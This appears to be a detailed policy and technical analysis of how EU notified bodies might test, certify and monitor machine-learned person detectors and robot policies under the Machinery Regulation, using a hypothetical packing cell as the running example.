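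Component certificates can save assessors from repeating tests, but they cover little of what matters for a learned controller. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises assessors to consider how the machine actually uses an electrical component and whether the certificate covers the relevant requirements of the Machinery Regulation. If the camera's power supply is certified as electrically safe, assessors have a good reason not to test it again, but the certificate is not evidence that the network detects people.

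The notified body has no express right to the training images or the network's parameters, so it has to agree on access with the manufacturer. Under DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026), testers may request further documents if necessary, but they examine program code only in justified cases. An assessor would learn very little from reading a learned detector's parameters. A working copy of the network and a record of which people and places appear in the training images would be much more useful. The assessor needs that record to tell whether a test image is new to the network. A manufacturer that wants to protect trade secrets can let the assessor work on its premises.

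### How often learned robots complete a task

Researchers rarely test learned policies for safety, but they publish how often the robot finishes its task. *R²-WAM* (2026) reports 20 attempts per condition at folding a shirt without human help. The table shows the results for two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and X-VLA, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Condition | π0.5 | X-VLA |
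|---|---|---|
| Familiar position and object | 65% (43–82%) | 40% (22–61%) |
| New position | 35% (18–57%) | 15% (5–36%) |
| New object | 50% (30–70%) | 20% (8–42%) |
| New position and new object | 35% (18–57%) | 10% (3–30%) |

Both models did worse whenever something changed, but 20 attempts are too few to measure the drop well. Even if a new position made no difference to π0.5, a gap as large as the one between 65% and 35% would appear by chance about one time in nine. Similarly, a robot that succeeds ten times out of ten could have a true success rate as low as 72%, according to the 95% intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026).

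Tests of single attempts also miss what happens over a working day, when parts end up in awkward places and small errors accumulate. Tommoro Robotics therefore had a humanoid do a logistics task for an hour at a time and counted how often someone had to step in. *Habilis-β* (2026) reports that with Tommoro's own model, the robot completed 124 tasks an hour with a success rate of 82.7%, and needed help every 137 seconds on average. With π0.5, it completed 19 tasks an hour with a success rate of 19.6%, and needed help every 46 seconds. Tommoro designed both the test and the winning model, so the comparison with π0.5 deserves some caution.

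The evidence on lighting is mixed. In *RoboLight* (2026), a real robot attempted each of three tasks 20 times under each change of light. Changes in colour reduced success most consistently. Most failures began when the gripper closed without securing the object and the robot carried on without it. But in *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, policies succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts even when the light's intensity changed by a factor of 500. The policies were much more sensitive to the position of the wrist camera.

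Dimming the lamps may not be a real test. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes 80 attempts with four policies, some at normal room light and some at about one eleventh of it. The cameras compensated so well that the images were barely darker. An assessor at the packing cell should therefore compare the recorded images, because a light meter can show a large change that is absent from the network's input.

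None of these success rates can be converted into a performance level. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a performance level depends on the circuit's architecture, the average time to a dangerous failure, how many dangerous failures the diagnostics detect, and how well the design resists common causes of failure. A robot that drops a shirt hasn't necessarily endangered anyone. The policy in the packing cell has no safety function, so a success rate of 65% would be a commercial problem but no reason to refuse a certificate.

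The figures matter if a manufacturer wants to rely on the policy itself to keep the arm away from people. Tommoro's robot needed help about 26 times an hour. It would stay within the limit for level d only if at most one in 26 million of those interventions involved a dangerous failure. Nobody has measured that proportion, and an hour-long test is far too short to do so.

### How often person detectors miss someone

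The published test of the system most like the packing cell's camera comes from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should stop when ceiling cameras detect a person. The 2,520 test images showed 7,532 people, and the detector missed 1,897 of them, or 25%. The researchers deliberately included difficult cases, such as people behind obstacles, so the detector would probably miss a smaller share in everyday use.

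Kurzidem and colleagues aimed for performance level b, which allows at most ten dangerous failures per million hours. They calculated that combining nine consecutive images would be enough, because a detector that misses a person in 25% of images would miss the same person in all nine only about four times in a million. As they point out, this holds only if the misses are independent. Their own examples suggest the misses aren't independent, because a person bending down to tie a shoe or a person behind a large box would look much the same in all nine images.

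The calculation also compares a probability per nine images with a rate per hour, and the two are comparable only if the manufacturer knows how often people approach. At the packing cell's 0.75 approaches an hour, four misses in a million would amount to about three dangerous failures per million hours, which is within level b. At ten images a second, a worker walks another 1.3 metres while the system waits for eight more images, so detection has to start that much further out.

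A system that reacts to a single detection will also slow the arm whenever the network briefly mistakes a coat for a person. To avoid this, the manufacturer could require several detections. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows how to calculate the effect, again for independent images. If m is the miss rate per image, n the number of images and k the number of detections required, then

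P(missed) = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − m)ⁱ × mⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. With nine images and a miss rate of 25%, requiring two detections instead of one raises the chance of missing a person from about one in 245,000 to one in 8,800.

Ordinary detectors are no better on everyday photographs. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) report that YOLOv8, a widely used detector, found 64.3% of the people in a public set of 2,693 images. This count is strict, because a person also counted as missed if the detector's box was slightly out of place. They then trained a second network to reject images in which YOLOv8 was likely to miss someone. YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images. The packing cell could slow the arm whenever such a monitor rejected an image, but 84.5% is still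 far below what the compact layout needs.

DGUV Test has published a test procedure for cameras on construction machines and other mobile machinery. A volunteer between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall stands or kneels in at least 20 places, facing different ways, once with a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without. In at least ten more places, an obstacle hides about a third of the volunteer's body. The system must detect the person and give a warning every time. It must also ignore a cylinder about the size of a barrel, even when the tester covers it in high-visibility material.

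That makes roughly 146 trials with a person. If these were a random sample of real approaches, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than about one in 49. The table compares this limit with the highest miss rate that would be acceptable in the compact packing cell at each performance level if its hardware never failed.

| Performance level | Most misses allowed | Shortfall after a perfect score |
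|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 7,500 approaches | 150 times |
| b | 1 in 75,000 | 1,500 times |
| c | 1 in 250,000 | 5,000 times |
| d | 1 in 750,000 | 15,000 times |
| e | 1 in 7.5 million | 150,000 times |

DGUV Test doesn't present its procedure as proof of a performance level. For a system that only warns a driver, 146 varied trials are a sensible check and would quickly expose a poor detector. But they leave out the packing cell's most awkward case, a worker crouching behind a tray. The volunteer may kneel in the open but must stand upright behind the obstacle, so a camera could pass without being tested on that case.

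### Drawing a test set for the packing cell

The notified body could design a better test for this cell. It would first need to learn how people approach the cell, for example from a few weeks of video, and then list the factors that might affect detection. Six postures, five kinds of clothing, four kinds of light, four degrees of concealment and eight directions give 3,840 combinations. A computer can pick from these at random so that the assessor doesn't unconsciously favour easy ones.

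To estimate the overall miss rate, the assessor should sample situations in proportion to how often they occur in the cell. That sample would contain very few crouching workers, so the assessor also needs a second sample of rare and difficult cases, and should report its results separately.

Each approach should count as one trial, however many images the camera takes. The volunteers should not appear in the training images, and the assessor should supply their clothes. Fifty volunteers approaching 20 times each provide better evidence than five approaching 200 times each, because one person's approaches resemble one another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a shared setup, the same operator or continuous running can also make robot trials correlated. It adds that confidence bounds don't show how a system performs when conditions change.

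The manufacturer should hand over the final network, with a checksum, before the assessor draws the test cases. Otherwise the manufacturer could adjust the network to suit those cases.

A fixed test set can lose its value even if nobody cheats. Suppose the notified body always uses the same 300 approaches and accepts no misses. A network that misses one person in 100 has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tries 20 such versions, and each misses different people, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The developer would submit that version, although it is no better than the rest.

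Developers have good reason to reuse tests when they compare versions of a controller. In *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on training humanoids for particular tasks, the robot made 100 attempts per task in each development cycle, always from the same set of starting positions, so that no version got an easier start. A notified body, however, needs to know how the robot performs from positions that nobody used to improve it.

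Replacing the old cases with similar ones may not help much. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined CALVIN, a simulated test in which an arm carries out five instructions in a row. The official test always starts with the blocks in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues moved the blocks elsewhere within the range used for training, X-VLA, one of the policies they tested, fell from an average of 4.17 completed instructions to 3.14. Drawing new sequences of instructions by the official method changed no policy's score by more than 0.11. The policies had adapted more to the test's narrow conditions than to its individual cases.

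A developer who knows those conditions can also collect training data that closely match them. On another simulated test, Jiang and colleagues trained small policies on demonstrations recorded close to the test conditions. The policies succeeded in 94.8% of attempts, almost matching the 95.8% reported for X-VLA, a model about 40 times larger with much broader training.

For the packing cell, 300 new approaches by the same volunteers in the same jackets would therefore be a poor replacement. The notified body should vary the people, clothes and positions more widely, while staying within the conditions for which the manufacturer sells the camera. It will have to show the developer some of the missed approaches so that the developer can correct the fault. Those approaches can then go into the training data, but the notified body should no longer use them for testing.

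### Which notified bodies can assess learned safety functions

A body's designation under the Machinery Regulation may cover vehicle lifts but not learned detectors, so manufacturers have to check whether the body's entry in the NANDO database includes items 5 and 6.

The clearest public claim of competence comes from the Danish Technological Institute. Its *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* describes the institute as "one of the few organisations in Europe" approved for this work. The institute doesn't name the others. Its example is a safety camera that detects people around robots, much like the one in the packing cell.

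The Danish Technological Institute's working definition of self-evolving behaviour includes frozen models, whose training ended before they went into operation. The institute would therefore treat the packing cell's frozen camera network as a product that needs a notified body, but its definition doesn't bind anyone else.

TÜV SÜD announced that it was the first notified body under the Machinery Regulation and could offer all three procedures for Annex I products. This suggests that its designation covers items 5 and 6, but the announcement doesn't list them. Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as 'Notified Body'* (2025) reports that TÜV Rheinland had also been designated by April 2025, but doesn't specify the product categories either.

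A company needs notification as well as accreditation before it can issue certificates. In December 2025, Intertek's German company was accredited but still waiting to be notified.

Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, requires a body that wants to certify high-risk machinery to apply for a wider scope and undergo an on-site assessment (*Arrangements for bodies transitioning to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2024). INAB examines whether the body can "consistently and credibly assess its own competence" and whether it accepts only work it can handle. This is reasonable for a category that could include almost any machine, but INAB mentions no specific check of assessors' knowledge of neural networks. Accreditation bodies elsewhere may ask for more, but they can no longer rely on the AI Act's rules for assessors, which recommendation CNB/M/00.514 had applied to machinery bodies.

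### Certificates and marketing claims

No EU type-examination certificate for a learned safety function appears to be public as of early December 2026, so there is no scope to quote. One may exist, since manufacturers don't have to publish their certificates. Notified bodies can already issue certificates for use from 20 January 2027, but the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery says the five years of validity start on the date of issue. A manufacturer that gets a certificate before 20 January therefore has less than five years to use it.

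A certificate for a conventional camera system shows how the scope might be worded. Under the old Machinery Directive, TÜV SÜD certified Pilz's PSENvip as a "Camera-based protection system for press brakes". The certificate gives a temperature range of 0 to 50 °C and a scanning range of 0.1 to 10 metres, and it makes the test report and user documentation a mandatory part of itself. For the packing cell's camera, a useful scope would also have to specify the network version, the mounting height, the lighting, and the postures and clothing that the tests covered.

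Some learned person detectors already carry voluntary certificates. LUIS Technology's product page *LUIS EDGE AI® CAMERA* advertises certification under DGUV Test's principles for assistance systems. Those principles cover systems that help a driver or operator, which DGUV Test does not regard as safety components under the Machinery Directive. Such a system doesn't need a performance level if it only informs or warns, or if it can brake the machine but isn't part of the manufacturer's required risk reduction. If the manufacturer relies on the system for that reduction, DGUV Test requires full functional safety and warns that its principles alone are not sufficient.

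So the certificate is evidence that an independent body tested the camera as an aid. The packing cell's manufacturer couldn't use it to justify shrinking the scanner's boundary. LUIS Technology advertises "The first safe AI camera", a slogan that doesn't refer to any legal category.

### Whether the assessors know enough

There is a good case that notified bodies can do this work. Engineers who have assessed laser scanners are familiar with much of it, including measuring delays, checking the circuit that slows the arm and looking for common causes of failure. Testing a finished detector doesn't require the skill to train one, and DGUV Test's procedure needs little more than a machine, a flat surface and a volunteer. The subject isn't entirely new to testing bodies either, as DGUV Test's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) shows. A body that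 lacks a specialist can also use a subcontractor, subject to the Machinery Regulation's rules.

The doubts are about assessors' judgement more than their ability to run tests. An assessor has to notice that a volunteer appears in the training images, that nine misses in a row aren't independent, or that dimming the lamps hardly changed the picture. Someone with long experience of relays and light curtains could easily overlook any of these. Without published certificates, outsiders can't check how well assessors have done so far.

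The notified bodies pool some expertise through a working group on AI in safety functions. According to the European Commission's minutes, in April 2025 they had not yet decided whether to create a standing group for the subject or assign it to their existing group on safety components. Their February 2026 list of standing groups includes none for AI, which suggests that they assigned it to the existing group. That group may well have the right people, but it also has to deal with every conventional safety component.

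Commercial ties are a further concern. The Danish Technological Institute offers to act as a manufacturer's "technical sparring partner" during development, and it also does type-examinations. The Machinery Regulation's independence rules require it to keep the two services apart, but with so few approved bodies, a manufacturer may have little choice but to approach the same organisation for both.

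The larger notified bodies can probably run a sound test of a camera that only backs up the scanner, because a few thousand well-chosen trials are enough for that design. Their judgement is much less trustworthy on the compact layout, where safety depends on whether two detectors fail independently. National authorities could check that judgement by giving several bodies the same two camera systems, one of which has a known blind spot for people in patterned jackets. A body that approved both would need better assessors before it certified a system for actual use.

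## What a certificate covers after updates and accidents

Suppose a notified body has tested the packing cell's camera system and issued an EU type-examination certificate to the cell's manufacturer. The certificate covers only what the body examined, but the cell may run for ten years or more, and the manufacturer will probably want to improve the network within months.

### Type, conditions and expiry

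A certificate applies to a type, identified by a type number, under any conditions the notified body attaches. The Machinery Regulation does not require the certificate to name a software version, although two networks sold under the same type number can fail to detect different people. Annex III requires a machine to show at any time which safety software it is running, so if the certificate named the version, an inspector could compare the installed network with the certified one.

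Under recommendation CNB/M/00.518 from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, the five years run from the date of issue, so a certificate issued on 15 December 2026 expires by 15 December 2031. To renew it, the manufacturer has to apply between 15 December 2030 and 15 June 2031. If the manufacturer misses that window, the notified body can still approve the type, but only until the original expiry date.

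If neither the type nor the state of the art has changed, the notified body renews the certificate without new tests. That will rarely be possible for a learned detector, because the technology changes quickly. The manufacturer also has to keep the type compliant as the state of the art advances, so a network that was compliant in 2027 may need a new review in 2029 even if nobody has changed it.

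When a certificate expires or the notified body withdraws it, the manufacturer has to stop selling that type. Factories that already own a cell can normally keep using it.

The law can also change during a certificate's five years. Delegated acts will add AI requirements to Annex III, but the legislators wrote no transitional rule for certificates issued under the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act has a grace period for models already on the market whose design stays the same, but it covers that Act's own obligations, so a manufacturer can't safely rely on it for Annex III. Notified bodies could issue supplementary certificates limited to AI safety, as the European Commission already allows for products certified under the old Machinery Directive. They would still have to know what the lens does to the image.

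### Reporting a change

Under Annex VII, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about "all modifications to the approved type", and about changes to the technical documentation that may affect compliance or the certificate's conditions. These modifications need further approval, which the body gives as an addition to the original certificate. The body examines the changed type and repeats any tests the change makes necessary. It must finish before the certificate expires, but Annex VII sets no other deadline for its answer.

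The wording leaves some doubt about whether a manufacturer must report a modification that it considers harmless. The phrase "that may affect the conformity" could apply to both kinds of change or only to changes to the documentation. This ambiguity matters little for a person detector, because any retraining may affect whom it detects.

### When the user becomes the manufacturer

A different test applies if the factory that bought the cell changes it. EU law defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change after the sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either added guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

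Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The factory would have to carry out a new conformity assessment, with a notified body if the modified system falls under item 5 or 6, and sign its own declaration. It would not have to repeat tests on unaffected machines in a larger assembly. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

This definition fits learned software badly. Suppose the factory's engineers retrain the camera network on pictures of their own staff, and it then misses more visitors. The change has increased the risk, and the manufacturer did not plan it. But the remedy might be to restore the old network or enlarge the scanner's boundary, and neither adds a guard or protective device. Read literally, the definition would then not cover the retraining, however dangerous the result. Recital 26, which gives the legislators'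 explanation of the rule, refers more broadly to "new significant protective measures", and a larger boundary might count as one. If the factory had to connect a second scanner to the safety controller, the retraining would be a substantial modification under either wording.

The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who become the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that might affect compliance. A distributor that retrained the same network before delivering the cell would probably meet that condition, even if the cell then needed no additional scanner.

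### Four changes to the packing cell

**Retraining on new data.** The manufacturer finds that the network misses people in patterned jackets and retrains it with new images. The certificate still covers the old type, but the manufacturer may have to correct the cells that use it. The new network isn't covered until the notified body approves an addition to the certificate. It is unclear how this applies to cells already in factories, since Annex VII deals with the approved type and does not mention updates to units already sold. It would make little sense to require approval for a new cell but not for an identical update to an old one. If the manufacturer retrains only the packing policy, and that policy has no safety function, the certificate is unaffected, but the manufacturer has to reassess the risks itself.

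Replacing a camera with an identical spare part is a repair, and the certificate still holds. If the original model is no longer made and the factory fits a camera with a wider lens, people look smaller in the image. The notified body never tested the network with that lens, so the certificate no longer covers the system. It is unclear who is responsible for a new assessment. The replacement is more than a repair if it affects compliance, but it is a substantial modification only if the cell also needs the additional protection described in the definition.

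If a robot cell moves to another warehouse, its certificate still holds as long as the new site meets the certificate's conditions, for instance on lighting and camera height. If the new site is darker, or many people there carry large boxes, the network may miss far more people even though the cell still matches the certified type. The law is unclear on whether a move alone can be a modification "by physical or digital means". It probably can't, so the company using the cell would not become its manufacturer, although it still has duties as an employer. A move within the EU is not a new "putting into service" either, because that term means first use in the Union. But a company that brings the same cell from the United States to Germany needs to have it assessed as a product new to the EU market.

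**Continuous learning across a fleet.** The manufacturer collects images from 500 cells, trains a new network every month and installs it in all of them. That makes 60 versions in five years, and the certificate covers only those the notified body has approved. If each cell instead adjusts its own network, there could be 500 different networks after a month, and no specimen could represent them all. The certificate could then cover them only if the approved type were defined as a learning procedure and its limits. The Machinery Regulation does not settle whether a type can be defined this way.

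### Approving a range of changes in advance

Under the AI Act, a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, normally makes an AI system a new system that needs a new assessment. Changes to a system that goes on learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The legislators explain this rule in *Recital 128*, which has a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act. The recital describes systems that adapt automatically, so it is a better fit for cells that adjust their own networks than for a manufacturer that retrains a frozen one.

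If machinery had a similar rule, the packing cell's manufacturer could ask the notified body to approve a plan for updates. Under the plan, the manufacturer could change only the training images, not the camera or the network's structure. Each new version would have to pass a set test for every posture, and the manufacturer would have to be able to restore the previous version within an hour.

The best argument for such a plan is safety. If the network misses people in patterned jackets, workers remain at risk while the manufacturer waits for approval of a fix. A manufacturer that pays for a review each time may also save up its corrections and release them once a year. Approving the plan would let the assessor examine the release test once and thoroughly instead of hurrying through 60 reviews.

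The case for fresh evidence is that retraining can change any part of a network's behaviour, including its response to people it used to detect. Restricting the training images does not restrict which behaviours change. Suppose one retraining in 20 produces a bad network, and each bad network has a 5% chance of passing the release test. Over 60 versions, the chance that at least one bad network reaches the factories is about 14%.

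Where the camera only backs up the scanner, a longer test solves much of this problem, because the manufacturer can replay a few thousand recorded approaches to each new version and add some new ones every time. Advance approval seems reasonable in that case. In the compact layout, each version would need millions of approaches, so approving a plan in advance would in practice mean approving networks whose miss rate nobody knows.

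The Machinery Regulation does not expressly allow advance approval of updates under EU type-examination. An update the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, but Annex VII still requires additional approval for changes to the type and makes no exception for planned ones. Delegated acts can't easily add an exception because they are confined to Annex III.

Under full quality assurance, the manufacturer has to report intended changes to its quality system, but Annex IX has no separate approval step for each new version of a product. If the approved system already describes how the company retrains, tests and releases networks, it could release all 60 versions under one approval, subject to the notified body's audits. A manufacturer that expects to retrain often should probably choose this procedure from the start.

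More guidance may come from the AI Act. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the EU's AI Office was developing guidelines on substantial modification. The guidelines would not bind notified bodies for machinery, but those bodies could still draw on them.

### After an accident

Suppose the camera misses a worker bending down behind a tray, and the arm crushes his hand. The national market surveillance authority can ask for the camera system's recorded decisions, which must be kept for a year, and for the five-year log of software versions. If it asks after 14 months, it can still learn which network was running, but perhaps not what the network detected. The authority can also obtain the technical documentation and test results from the notified body. The Machinery Regulation does not give the injured worker a right to any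 of these records.

If the manufacturer has reason to believe that the cell does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and inform the authorities if there is a risk to people. But one accident does not prove non-compliance. Suppose 1,000 cells each run for 6,000 hours a year and the camera exactly meets its target of 0.4 dangerous misses per million hours. The fleet would still have two or three dangerous misses a year. A manufacturer could decide in good faith that the accident resulted from one of these and report nothing.

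The authority does not have to accept that conclusion. If it has sufficient reason to believe that the cell presents a risk, it must evaluate the cell against all the relevant requirements. If the cell fails, the authority orders corrective action and informs the notified body. If the manufacturer does not comply in time, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales of the cell, or have it withdrawn or recalled. If neither another member state nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified throughout the EU. Even if the cell meets every requirement, the authority can order measures against a remaining risk, so a valid certificate doesn't protect the manufacturer from a recall.

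The notified body can withdraw the certificate after a review. Annex VII requires reviews after modifications, after advances in the state of the art and before the certificate expires, but does not mention accidents. The body's powers are clearer under full quality assurance. If it finds during monitoring that a product no longer complies, it must require corrective action and, if necessary, suspend or withdraw its approval.

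### Whether the notified body is liable

The leading EU ruling on what notified bodies owe to injured people is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), which concerns breast implants. A French manufacturer had used industrial silicone in the implants and then become insolvent. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, which had audited the manufacturer's quality system. She argued that checking the manufacturer's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone.

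The Court held that the body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through business records. But once there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also found that the body's involvement is meant to protect end users. Whether end users can claim damages from the body depends on national law, which must not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible.

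National courts had disagreed before the ruling. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not the manufacturer had deceived it, while the German courts that had dealt with such cases rejected liability.

*Schmitt* was about medical devices, but the Machinery Regulation gives notified bodies a similar role, so courts may well reason in the same way. The injured packing worker would have a weak claim if the body had tested the camera properly and heard of no problems afterwards. His claim would be stronger if the body had done nothing after the authority told it that the camera had missed workers before. It might also be stronger if the assessor had overlooked that the test volunteers appeared in the training images. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance unless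 the state assumes liability, but insurance helps the worker only if national law gives him a claim.

### Monitoring from 2028

The European Union's July 2026 regulation requires the delegated acts to carry over the AI Act's duties on monitoring and incident reporting. Once they do, the manufacturer of a high-risk system would have to follow a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. The Commission must publish guidance on such plans under the AI Act, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. A reporting duty modelled on the AI Act would also require the manufacturer to report the crushed hand, even if it had not concluded that the cell was non-compliant.

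The new requirements will probably not apply to cells sold before they take effect, because products have to meet Annex III when they go on the market. At present, the machine may keep recorded decision data only to demonstrate conformity to an authority, and the delegated acts will also have to deal with this limit. Unless the Commission changes it, manufacturers may need a separate set of data for monitoring.

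Monitoring could also supply the evidence that is hard to collect before sale. In the compact layout, each time the scanner stopped a robot running at full speed would count as a probable miss by the camera. The fleet of 1,000 cells would record the 5.6 million approaches needed to support the camera's target in about 15 months, if the network stayed the same and missed nobody. During that time, the test would expose workers to cells whose cameras had not yet been shown to meet the target.
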